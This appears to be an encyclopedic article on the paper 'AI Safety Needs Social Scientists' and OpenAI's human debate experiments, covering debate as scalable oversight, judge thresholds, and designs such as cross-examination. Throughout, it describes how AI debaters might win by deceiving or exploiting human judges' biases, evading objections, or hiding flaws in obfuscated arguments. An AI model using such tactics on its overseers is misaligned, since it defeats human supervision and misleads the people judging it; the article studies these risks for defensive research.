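# "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" and OpenAI's human debate experiments

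## Debate as a training method and its dependence on a human judge

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is a paper about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do reliably what people want. The online journal Distill published it on 19 February 2019, when Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who wrote it, both worked at the AI company OpenAI. Many alignment methods rely on human judgment, with a machine learning from people's answers to questions. Irving and Askell argued that nobody knew how well people would judge, that only experiments on people could show this, and that machine learning researchers lacked the background to run such experiments. Their main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. AI systems at the time could not yet argue in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed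 using people as the debaters.

### Learning from human answers

The method starts from the fact that people cannot write down what they want in enough detail for a machine. In a 2018 talk, Askell used the rule "do not harm someone needlessly" as an example. Almost everyone sees that pushing a person over during a handshake breaks the rule and that pushing a person out of the path of a car does not, but it is much harder to write out the difference for every situation a machine might encounter.

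The AI system proposes actions or statements, and developers ask people which are better. A second model, the reward predictor, learns to imitate these judgments, and the developers train the system to produce whatever the predictor scores highly. They have to change the questions as the system learns new behaviour, because the predictor is accurate only on the kinds of cases it has seen. "Better" covers both facts and values, so "rain falls from clouds" and "rain is good for plants" would both count as good things for a system to say. By early 2019 the approach had worked on Atari games, simple robotics and small grid worlds. It has since become common practice, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) still describes it as relying on people's ability to detect and correct a model's errors.

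Irving and Askell gave four reasons to expect wrong answers from people. The first is bias, both cognitive and ethical (favouring one's own group, for example), and a direct question tends to draw a fast, intuitive reply when a slower one would be better. The second is missing knowledge. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice depends on both medicine and law, and some questions need more specialties than any one person has. Third, people have limited capacity to think, so a position in Go or the design of the best transit system may be too complex for them to work through. Fourth, the correct answer may depend on the community. In a trust game, an investor hands money to a trustee, who decides how much to give back, and the proper amount differs from place to place. Asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return might reveal the local norm, but asking how much most trustees *do*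 return would not.

Irving and Askell held that a right answer exists in all these cases. They suggested defining it as the answer a person would give with their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge at hand and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Nobody can carry out the procedure, and Irving and Askell conceded that the idea may not be well defined for real people.

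The problem gets worse as AI systems become more capable. A system that is more capable than its evaluators can give answers that sound right but are wrong in ways they do not notice, and training then rewards it for those answers. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a system trained on human judgments may have no standard of truth other than human approval. In *Safety at OpenAI*, the slides for a talk on 24 April, Irving (2019) drew the reward a human predicts and the actual reward as two curves that diverge around human level. He proposed having AI systems help people supervise AI systems, and debate is one way to do this.

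### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules of debate. Two AI agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so neither agent can gain by helping its opponent.

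Training uses self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs, in which the agents play the game repeatedly and shift towards whatever wins. To save human time, a model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of these games. After training, a user can watch a debate or just take the opening answer, on the theory that an agent that has learned which answers survive attack will open with one of them.

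This reward does not refer to truth. The agents learn to win, so they give honest answers only if honesty wins with that particular judge. The 2018 paper therefore rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The 2019 paper states the same hope as a hypothesis that optimal play, in which agents give the argument most convincing to a human, results in true, useful answers. Neither agent has to lie, so if the hypothesis holds, two strong agents should often give the same answer and tie, because disagreeing with a true statement would lose. Experiments usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one instead, so that one has to lie and the experimenter can see whether honesty wins.

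Both papers use the example of choosing where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice cannot rebut that, she loses, and the judge should go to Bali. She cannot avoid losing by switching to Hawaii at this point, because Bob's answer was enough to beat her original one.

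A debate about choosing between Bali and Alaska leaves out most of the relevant considerations, such as the beaches, the jet lag and the cost of the flight. The possible points and replies form a branching tree, and a single debate follows one path through it. That path is informative because a strong debater can foresee which arguments would succeed. If complaining about Bali's heat would have won, Alice would have done that. (In one version she does. Bob replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January.) Her loss with the passport argument is therefore evidence that her other arguments would have lost too. Similarly, a beginner at Go cannot assess a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and the result of a game between two professionals is evidence about the moves they decided against.

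This inference depends on the debaters' skill, and Irving gave an example of it failing. Alice says there are no black swans, and that if there were, Bob could find one. Bob cannot find one. His failure is strong evidence if he is very good at searching but weak evidence otherwise, and the judge may not be able to tell from the argument alone how good he is. Irving did not think matching the two agents in strength was enough to solve this. He listed several partial fixes, ending with "something else?".

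The 2018 paper also offers an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. In this analogy, the judge is a computer program limited to quick calculations. Alone, it can answer only easy questions. With one adviser, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check. With two perfect debaters, it can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is far larger and that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

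Irving and colleagues stressed that this was only an analogy. The program in the theorem follows its instructions without error, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The theorem does not cover a judge who gets tired or has made up their mind beforehand. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to conclude from the theorem that a human judge could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems.

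Their one formal experiment also left people out. It used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the six pixels were picked at random from the digit, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who saw the whole picture then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the pictures. When the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit in advance, and won if the judge made any wrong guess, the figure dropped to 74.4%. In this experiment, at least, debate evidently made a weak judge much more accurate. But a human judge can be told false things and swayed by existing opinions, while these debaters could only reveal real pixels and the classifier had no opinions about digits.

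### The judge threshold

Human judges err in systematic ways. One example in the 2018 paper is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge strongly believes, Bob's rebuttal may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI admitted that people "might simply be poor judges", even after the agents had narrowed their dispute to the simplest possible facts.

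*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* described debate as an amplifier of the judge's strengths or weaknesses. A strong judge can follow and check arguments they could never have come up with, and a judge who drops a bias when somebody points it out could still produce unbiased debates. But a weak judge who gladly accepts statements that flatter a prejudice rewards debaters for supplying them, and the result gets worse as the debaters get better at winning. Irving and Askell wrote that an optimal debater might then be "quite malicious". They conjectured that debate favours truth if the judge's ability is above some threshold and amplifies the judge's errors if it is below.

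The ability to judge a debate depends partly on character. Askell, who was already presenting the idea as speculative in 2018, spoke of a threshold of "rationality and goodness". In her example, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tell a person that one of that person's decisions was biased. Someone reasonable enough thanks them and gives a better answer next time. If appeals to judges' worst natures convince them, a system trained on their verdicts will learn to make those appeals.

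"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) says in a footnote that the threshold for judges is "only intuition" and gives two ways it could fail. The region between clear success and clear failure might be very wide, in which case there would be no clear threshold for a judge to exceed. Or the threshold might vary by question, so that even quite strong judges fall short on many of them. The second possibility seems a bigger problem for testing judges, because a good score on one topic would then be weak evidence of how a judge would do on another.

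The claim had also weakened over time. In May 2018 Irving and colleagues wrote that the PSPACE argument "indicates" that some threshold exists. In April 2019 Irving told an audience that the complexity analogies "support this a bit" and that the threshold was "mostly an educated guess". Paul Christiano, his co-author on the debate paper, shared that guess. Irving had tried to build mathematical models of game trees that would show threshold behaviour but had not found a satisfactory one.

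The same slides place humans near the threshold, which would be an odd coincidence, and Irving offered a historical argument to explain it. Life evolved slowly for about four billion years, and then humans took over the world in the last 70,000. Perhaps a species that crosses some threshold of reasoning builds a technological civilisation almost at once, so any species able to ask the question would have crossed recently and still be close to the threshold. This argument requires the threshold for building a civilisation to be roughly the same as the one for judging debates between machines, and it covers only reasoning ability, not morality. Irving concluded that people should widen their margin above the threshold. To measure that margin, he suggested using questions with known answers, paying debaters more for a successful lie than for successful honesty, and raising the premium until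 the honest debaters lose.

A later post from the UK's AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, replaces the single threshold with a more exact assumption that people answer at most a small fraction of questions wrongly, though nobody knows which. Under its proposed rule, the debater attacking a claim may overwrite up to that fraction of the human answers, so a claim survives only if the case for it can withstand that much error. However, the fraction depends on which questions are counted. Trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that people seldom meet, and if human errors are concentrated there, a low error rate on ordinary questions would offer no protection. Experiments have not settled whether people judge well enough for debate to work. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*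 reported encouraging results, while *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reported discouraging ones.

### Where the paper came from

Irving came up with debate while thinking about amplification, Christiano's scheme in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for an AI system to answer. In a March 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, he said the other influence was AlphaGo, which had shown how far a machine could get in a zero-sum game. He also said human flaws were the most important reason for concern about the method.

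Work on the human side began before the 2019 paper. Askell presented the project at the EA Global conference in London in 2018 and asked experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists and behavioural economists to get in touch. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati led a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, which several OpenAI researchers helped to organise. According to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the participants continued to meet regularly, and the company was hiring social scientists to do the research full time. Irving said in March that nobody on the project had experience of running human experiments of this kind.

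The Reflection team, one of four safety teams in Irving's slides, was responsible for this work at OpenAI. Its task was to learn what humans want by asking them questions, and to get answers that people would endorse "after reflection". By the second half of 2019, a group called Reflection-Humans was running the research. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues trace it to the original debate proposal and to the call for work on the human side of AI safety.

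## The case for replacing AI debaters with people, and the doubts about it

In early 2019, OpenAI's work on debate in language had reached only what Irving, in his Future of Life Institute interview, called "zero step" or "one step" debate, where one system answers a question and a person says whether the answer is good. But much of the uncertainty about debate concerned the judge, and people could stand in for the AI debaters, so Irving and Askell proposed debates in which both the debaters and the judge were people. Researchers in human–computer interaction already used a similar method, the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a person secretly plays the part of a machine. In Irving and Askell's version, the judges would know that the debaters were people.

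The alternative was to wait for better language models, which could have delayed the discovery of problems with human judges. A judge's prejudices or muddled reasoning may never come up in the simple tasks that safety research mostly used at the time. They are more likely to show in a conversation about a question that involves values. If people turned out to be bad judges, finding out early would give researchers time to switch to another method, or governments time to slow down dangerous development.

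Irving and Askell also thought a failure would be more convincing than a success. They expected alignment to get harder as systems became more capable, so a method that failed with human debaters would probably fail with stronger ones, while a success might not last. This is probably the best argument for the experiments, but it isn't conclusive, because a stronger AI would also be better at exposing lies, and an honest debater who loses today might win with more skill.

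### What the experiment has to measure

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* poses the experimental question: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" The word "winning" matters because training pushes AI debaters towards whatever wins, however rare or unnatural it is. If debaters were picked at random, honesty might usually win even though practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. So the experimenter has to train the debaters, let them practise against each other, and keep the ones who win before measuring the judges. A new task may require new debaters or more training. Even then, somebody might find a better strategy.

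Choosing a task is also difficult. Irving and Askell listed nine criteria, two of which make measurement possible. The experimenters have to know the true answer independently of the debate, even though they eventually want to use debate where nobody knows the answer. They also need enough questions, judges and debaters for statistical significance, and the number grows quickly if they compare many versions of the rules.

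Four criteria make the debate a real contest. The false answer must be plausible and the judge must not know the right one in advance, or the honest debater will win for uninteresting reasons. The debaters must know more than the judge, since otherwise one could ask the judge instead. A complete proof must be too long to fit into the debate, or a debater could write it out and never have to respond to the opponent. The judge must also be able to check something. Arguing about whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if only the debaters saw it land.

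The last three concern whether the result applies to the debates that matter. The task should be free of tells, such as tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time it takes to make up a plausible lie. Showing judges a finished transcript removes some of these. Ideally, the questions are realistic ones from science, mathematics or ethics. Optionally, the task involves a known bias, such as racial prejudice, so that the experimenters can see whether debate helps judges set it aside or makes it worse.

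Hardly any task meets all nine criteria. A task needs a known answer and a plausible false one, which amounts to being "not too hard" and "not too easy". Experts who know enough for an interesting debate are scarce, which limits the data, and they may not be good at lying. Bias matters most on subjects where people disagree about the truth. Askell, who had sorted an earlier version of the list into essential and optional items, pointed out another conflict. AI systems will have to argue about probabilities, but people find such arguments hard to judge. Running many experiments that each cover a few criteria would help, but it would take longer and could miss how the criteria interact.

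Researchers can sometimes test debate on questions where they know only part of the truth. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 CVs to real employers under white-sounding or African American-sounding names, and otherwise identical CVs drew different numbers of replies. Nobody knows whether a given applicant deserved a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't decide it. Irving and Askell suggested adding a few steps of debate to this task, since an argument that relied on the name might strike judges as obviously racist. If a debater could win by subtly using the name to frighten the judge, debate would have failed. One drawback is that the judges, unlike the original employers, would know they were in an experiment.

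Psychologists' standard gambles are less suitable. For example, a person might choose between $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 with 40% probability and $3 otherwise. A debater can show in one line that the gamble is worth $2.20 on average, which leaves a dishonest opponent with little to say.

### The pixel game

OpenAI built a prototype website for a very simple version of debate between people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them has to lie about which it is. The judge sees a blank screen, on which the debaters draw rectangles and describe what is inside them. At the end, each debater may reveal one pixel of the photograph, which is the only move that cannot be a lie.

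In the published example, the animal is a dog. The honest debater marks a long, floppy ear. The dishonest debater marks a smaller part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. The honest debater answers that a cat's head would then be next to it, but there is only brick there. The dishonest debater says the cat is behind the bricks. The honest debater marks a rectangle that is all one colour and says it would contain an edge if that were true. The dishonest debater then resigns.

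Honest debaters won most of the informal games by narrowing the dispute to smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could settle it. The game does well on most of the criteria. Photographs are plentiful, the answer is obvious to the debaters, and the full argument would be a huge list of pixels. But it doesn't involve real questions or known biases, and the judge can easily ruin it by asking each side to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds. The honest debater can read them off, while a human liar has to quickly invent a consistent picture, which an AI might do without trouble. Irving and Askell couldn't tell whether the honest wins reflected anything more than this human limitation, and they were wary of running a full version without help from people who design experiments on humans.

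### Two debates between experts

For a more realistic test, two experts in a field can debate in front of a layperson. They agree on the answer beforehand, and one then has to argue against it. The experts' shared opinion only approximates the truth, but Irving and Askell considered it good enough. The experts could also be people who know a lot about cricket or local customs, which would make debaters easier to find.

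The first such debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal, which would mean that letting a computer toss coins doesn't allow it to solve more problems quickly. The debaters could point to short pieces of mathematical definitions on Wikipedia, but not to a page that answered the question. To limit cues that might give away who was honest, the debaters wrote most of the transcript with little input from the layperson in the room and then showed it to others.

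In one of OpenAI's debates, the lay judge sided with the dishonest debater. Irving, the honest debater, told the Future of Life Institute that the judge had misunderstood his statement of the question early on. The judge said so little that Irving never noticed, and he seemed to be defending a harder position than he was. The failure came from the format more than from any clever lie, so OpenAI let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate.

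A judge who asks questions risks showing a dishonest debater which weaknesses to exploit. Irving still thought that experiments should reveal as much as possible about the judge to the debaters. If debate is safe only when the debaters know little about the judge, it probably won't stay safe with very strong AI.

The second debate was about how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of the inputs to a circuit of "and", "or" and "not" gates makes its output true. Red, the dishonest debater, answered that a circuit with N inputs takes about N² steps. Blue, the honest debater, answered that the time probably grows exponentially. For 100 inputs, Red's answer gives 10,000 steps, while the best quantum method that only tries out inputs, without looking inside the circuit, needs about 2⁵⁰, or a million billion. Nobody has proved the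 answer for methods that do look inside the circuit, so the "truth" in this debate was partly expert opinion. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, which had to be genuine, and could lie about everything else.

Red claimed to have an algorithm that starts with every input at zero, lets the state drift slowly towards other settings, and constantly checks that the state is either still all zeros or a solution. In quantum mechanics, frequent checking can stop a system from changing, and Red concluded that the state could drift only to a solution. Blue agreed that this effect exists but argued that the checks would leave the state stuck near zero. The judge asked for the calculation, but neither debater had done it, and Blue admitted to not knowing exactly which step of Red's argument to dispute.

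So Blue pressed Red for the exact rule for how the state changes. A quantum state assigns each possibility a number called an amplitude, and the square of its size is the probability of finding that possibility. The squares therefore have to sum to 1, and Blue used the Wikipedia quotation to support this fact. Red's rule was to increase the solution's amplitude by a small fraction of itself at every step and subtract the same amount from the amplitude of the all-zeros state.

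Blue first objected that moving equal amounts keeps the sum of the amplitudes fixed, which contradicts a law about the sum of their squares. This objection failed because, as Red replied, a rule can preserve both sums. Blue then worked out a single step in algebra. For example, if the solution has amplitude 0.1 and the fraction is 0.01, the amount that moves is 0.001. The transcript has a plus sign where Red's description requires a minus, so the table shows both versions.

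| | Solution | All zeros | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.1 | 0.99499 | 1 |
| After, if all zeros falls as Red described | 0.101 | 0.99399 | 0.9982 |
| After, with the printed plus sign | 0.101 | 0.99599 | 1.0022 |

Neither total is 1, so Red's rule is impossible with either sign. Red answered that the algorithm measures the state after every step and rescales the amplitudes. Blue pointed out that the contradiction arises before the measurement, and the debate then reached its 3,000-word limit.

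The judge in the room and everyone who later read the transcript identified Blue as honest. The exchange is a good example of how debate should work, because it reduced a broad claim about quantum computers to a sum that a patient layperson could check. But Red had also spent several turns resisting requests for the exact rule, and a judge might have chosen Blue for that reason without following the algebra. Irving and Askell offered the transcript as an illustration and said not to treat it as data. Askell said that people in these early trials seemed to shift their views in the right direction, but that there was too little evidence to be sure.

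### Doubts and replies

The main worry in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* is that experiments could make a method look successful when it doesn't work. Human debaters could easily cause this by lying badly. Apart from lawyers, politicians and perhaps philosophers, experts have little practice in building a false but consistent story, and many people dislike lying. If the honest side wins for this reason, the result doesn't show whether it would win against an AI that lies well. Training and finished transcripts reduce the problem, but the paper doesn't claim that they remove it.

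Both debaters may also perform far below their best, so Irving and Askell trust comparisons between debate formats more than absolute scores. A finding that one format beats another is more likely to hold as debaters improve than a finding that it leads to the truth 90% of the time. Even the comparison may not carry over to AI systems, because their strengths differ from people's and the better format for human debaters could be the worse one for them. The experiments would still be useful without identifying a single best format if they reduced the number of designs that researchers later have to test with machines.

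Debate also does not have to work on every question. If people judge some topics badly, developers can try to stop AI systems from pretending to answer on those topics. Irving wanted a debater to be able to win by admitting ignorance. He told the Future of Life Institute that this depends on the strong assumption that humanity can safely postpone its hardest ethical decisions. He hoped that civilisation is not like the driver of a car without brakes, who has to swerve left or right immediately. His interviewer objected that postponement works only if people coordinate and nobody has a reason to go ahead alone, and Irving agreed.

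Another doubt is that researchers may abandon debate for some other method. The paper answers, "The algorithms may change; humans will not", and argues that part of what researchers learn about judges should carry over. This seems right for findings such as how people handle evidence about their own biases, but less so for findings about a particular set of debate rules.

The paper has no comparable answer to the last doubt, which is whether the results will hold for AI systems much stronger than any human debater. It calls this "a hard ask" and says the problem is fundamental, since nobody can experiment on future systems yet.

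Irving has since become more emphatic about it. By 2026 he had worked at Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute and had co-founded Resolution, a research organisation. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026), an interview recorded that June, he argued that the evidence for well-behaved AI comes from models that are still worse than people in many ways. He expects a "phase shift" beyond human level and doesn't know which way it will go. One of his reasons is that Sparrow, a DeepMind model from around 2022, had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions but readily wrote racist poems after its developers trained it on poetry as well.

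Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Dario Amodei, his co-author on the debate paper and now head of Anthropic, did not share this distrust when they discussed it in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew. The interviewer suggested that better models would also generalise better. Irving thought that might be true, but that developers rely on it too much.

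He was talking about training AI systems, but the same worry applies to all-human debates. Even if the judges stay the same, the arguments they hear may change when AIs replace the human debaters. A judge who can handle every trick a human physicist thinks of may still be fooled by one that no human would have found.

But human debaters are still closer than machines to the eventual setting in the length of debate they can sustain. Irving said that AI systems lose accuracy after a couple of turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours and make dozens or hundreds of points. He also credited OpenAI's later human experiments with finding a serious weakness in debate before anyone had a theory of it.

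### Who should run the experiments

The 2019 paper sought help from more fields than Askell had in London, adding political science and social psychology and welcoming neuroscientists and lawyers. The researchers' job would be partly engineering, because an AI developer can train judges, drop the bad ones and let the rest work in teams, while a psychologist studying everyday behaviour can't retrain the subjects. Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting encouraged Irving and Askell. It found that some amateurs stayed more accurate than professionals for years, and that brief training in probability still helped a year or two later. They hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way, and listed seven questions about judging ability for social scientists to study.

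"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" also suggests that aligning a very advanced system might take thousands or tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions, with many researchers to train the judges and check their work. A project of that size would need collaborations that take years to build.

A later post, *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research*, argues that readers took the title too broadly. Its author, Vael, is a computational cognitive scientist who had run experiments with thousands of participants. Vael read the paper as describing one specialised job, for researchers at roughly doctoral level who run experiments on people, write code and know some machine learning. Vael roughly estimated that there were between zero and two such openings a year. DeepMind was filling a single position at the time, and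 one applicant reported that the early stages covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, with no questions about research on human subjects. Irving and Askell had written that the experiments would not require a background in machine learning.

Vael's favourite criticism of the post was that the number of jobs doesn't show how much the work is needed. Employers may not have created the positions that the problem requires, and one commenter guessed that AI safety could absorb more than 5,000 social scientists over 30 years. Another commenter, who had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government, had found sociologists "massively useful", though in law and policy. Vael's estimate is good evidence about careers and suggests that AI companies were slow to take up the paper's proposal on any scale, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the experiments were worth doing.

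## What OpenAI's 2019 experiments took from the paper and what they changed

Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving did most of OpenAI's work on all-human debate in the second half of 2019. Barnes and colleagues wrote that the work followed from the call for research on the human side of AI safety, and one of the four, Ouyang, came from social science. Ouyang had been a graduate student and postdoctoral researcher at CoCoLab, a Stanford laboratory, and had published from the university's psychology department. Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues (2016), in *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs*, described software that searches for the experiment most likely to distinguish between competing theories. For a classic study of how people learn categories, it found a design that they expected to be about 2.5 times as informative as the original.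 Irving had a doctorate in computer science, and Barnes had studied the subject at Cambridge, according to *Beth Barnes*, a profile by CSER, a research centre there. Askell was not one of the main researchers, but the team thanked her for helpful conversations.

In April 2019 Irving planned to take a working form of debate and "stretch it until it breaks" by paying more and more for successful lies, then fit a theory to the results and extrapolate. This required a form of debate in which honesty won under ordinary rewards, and the team spent the second half of the year looking for one.

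### The first design and the 90% target

In the team's first, fairly conventional experiment, two debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the finished transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. The one that was easier to beat was their accuracy before they had read anything. The harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer. A debate that can't beat this second baseline is no better than one adviser who may be lying. Later studies call a similar comparison consultancy.

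Even the workers who passed a screening test rushed through the task. The team also suspected that judges needed to talk to the debaters, as Irving had concluded from the debate on P and BPP. So they switched to better judges who could ask questions. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. This is probably the most important result of the early work, because it ruled out careless judging as the explanation. Barnes and colleagues gave no success rate, so it is hard to tell how often the debates failed.

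They then dropped the statistical comparisons and set a target. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, and it should feel to everyone involved that the liar has a fundamental disadvantage. Theoretical models of debate give honesty this kind of systematic advantage, and a narrow win over a baseline would not have shown that it exists in practice. The target was also much quicker to check. (Barnes still preferred a high bar of this kind to a statistically significant edge in a 2025 exchange with Irving.)

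Irving and Askell had trusted comparisons between debate formats more than absolute scores. The team did set an absolute target, but used it mainly to decide when to stop changing the rules and did not offer it as a prediction about AI debaters. They worked mostly among themselves and with a few contractors. When a debate failed, they tried to state the problem exactly, wrote a rule to fix it, and debated again. They postponed a modified version of Irving's April plan until a format worked reliably. They then meant to try harder questions, invite outsiders to break the format, and perhaps offer a bounty.

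### Physics puzzles

The team tried several subjects before settling on *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, ignoring the tiny weight of the air, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that much water.) The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, while the judge saw short quotations. They preferred physics because it made judges reason with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, and debate would eventually have to work in such cases.

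The OpenAI team listed six requirements for a good question, compared with nine in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They kept about half of the older list: attentive judges should often get the question wrong while debaters reliably get it right, there should be one clearly correct answer, and no simple argument should settle the matter. The team added that experimenters should be able to follow the physics, so that they could see which claims were false and why a debate had gone wrong. They also wanted debaters to understand the answer, not just know it. A question about the odd behaviour of slinkies failed this test because videos showed what happens, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation. Other questions had a reasonable case for a second answer, which the team noticed only when they tried to construct the dishonest argument.

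The new list did not require a large supply of questions and judges, the absence of tells, or a known bias such as racial prejudice. These omissions make sense for a team that wanted "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". They also meant the experiments could reveal very little about prejudice or strong feelings, two of the original reasons for studying human judges.

### Evasion and ambiguity

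In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater could avoid the weak part of the argument. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" density meant, and added a new question to take back control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. A dishonest debater could also break the problem down in a misleading way using only true statements, and the honest debater then spent the debate attacking that breakdown and never gave a better one.

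The team responded with structured recursion, in which each round of debate deals with one part of the previous round. The debaters simultaneously write arguments of two to four claims, each argument no longer than 250 characters, and then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can accept an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and this repeats until nothing is left to challenge or the debate reaches its maximum depth. The judge decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

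Barnes and colleagues illustrated this with prime numbers. The liar claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate moves to the claim that there are five up to 10, when there are four, and then that there are two "between 5 and 10". To catch the lie, the judge now just has to notice that 7 is the only prime in that range. However, the liar could reply that "between" includes 5. That would make the last claim true, but 5 would then count twice in the total, and a judge looking only at the last round might not notice.

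This ambiguity was a serious problem in the physics debates. One puzzle involved an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the tub overflows. "Displacement" here can mean the water pushed aside by the ice alone or by the ice and the air bubble together. Suppose the iceberg weighs 900 kg and so displaces 900 litres of water, 700 with ice and 200 with trapped air. When the air escapes, water fills the hole and the iceberg sinks until 900 litres of ice are below the surface. The ice alone now displaces more than before, but the total is still 900 litres, so the tub doesn't overflow.

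The liar could claim to have meant the ice when the honest debater denied that the displacement increased, then switch back to meaning the total when the honest debater denied that the water would spill. A good judge with time to think might work this out, but the honest debater had very little space to explain it, and the explanation did not reliably work.

Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but nobody can foresee all the questions an opponent will ask. Cross-examination, which came out of a conversation with a colleague, Chelsea Voss, commits debaters to their claims without such a list. A debater can question a copy of the opponent as it was when it wrote the disputed statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't choose the meaning that now suits the opponent. If it says that "displacement" means the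 ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says that the air counts too, they attack the claim that displacement increased. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

People can't be copied like this, as an AI system can, so the human version needed a substitute. One option was to return to the earlier round whenever an answer was surprising, settle what had been meant, and replay the debate from there. That relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely. Another was to give each debater a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. In the first version, which the team had not yet tried, the other side won if it could tell which answer came from the teammate. A reader of the write-up objected that a blind guess would be right half the time, so anyone expecting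 to lose should demand the test. By late 2020 the team had dropped the guessing, and the teammate just answered the question.

Cross-examination improved debate in theory as well as in practice. In the complexity analogy, it extends what perfect debaters can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that computer scientists believe is larger. Although it came out of experiments with people, the team designed it for machines, and people could only approximate it.

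The team made other changes during 2020. In *Debate update*, a report from that December, Barnes and Christiano described a better test for judges, who had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The team also changed how it scored probabilities. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, that debater looks more accurate 98% of the time. The new scoring penalized confident mistakes heavily enough that giving the honest probability led to a better expected score.

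Debaters also had to give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. Barnes explained the reasoning to the podcast host Daniel Filan in April 2021. An honest debater can give up points to steer the debate towards a mistake, because finding it wins the debate, while a liar who keeps giving up points to attack a sound argument never gets them back. This works only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is.

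### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes ran into the difficulty while arguing both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. Yet an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the wrong step. A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but debate is supposed to spare judges from weighing two large arguments against each other.

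The 2020 report called this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater gives a long argument with a few false steps, and neither side knows where they are. Barnes and Christiano illustrated it with the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two unknown primes, has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a test showing that the number is not prime and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to be sure which. The dishonest debater can also say that the proof of the test has a mistake somewhere.

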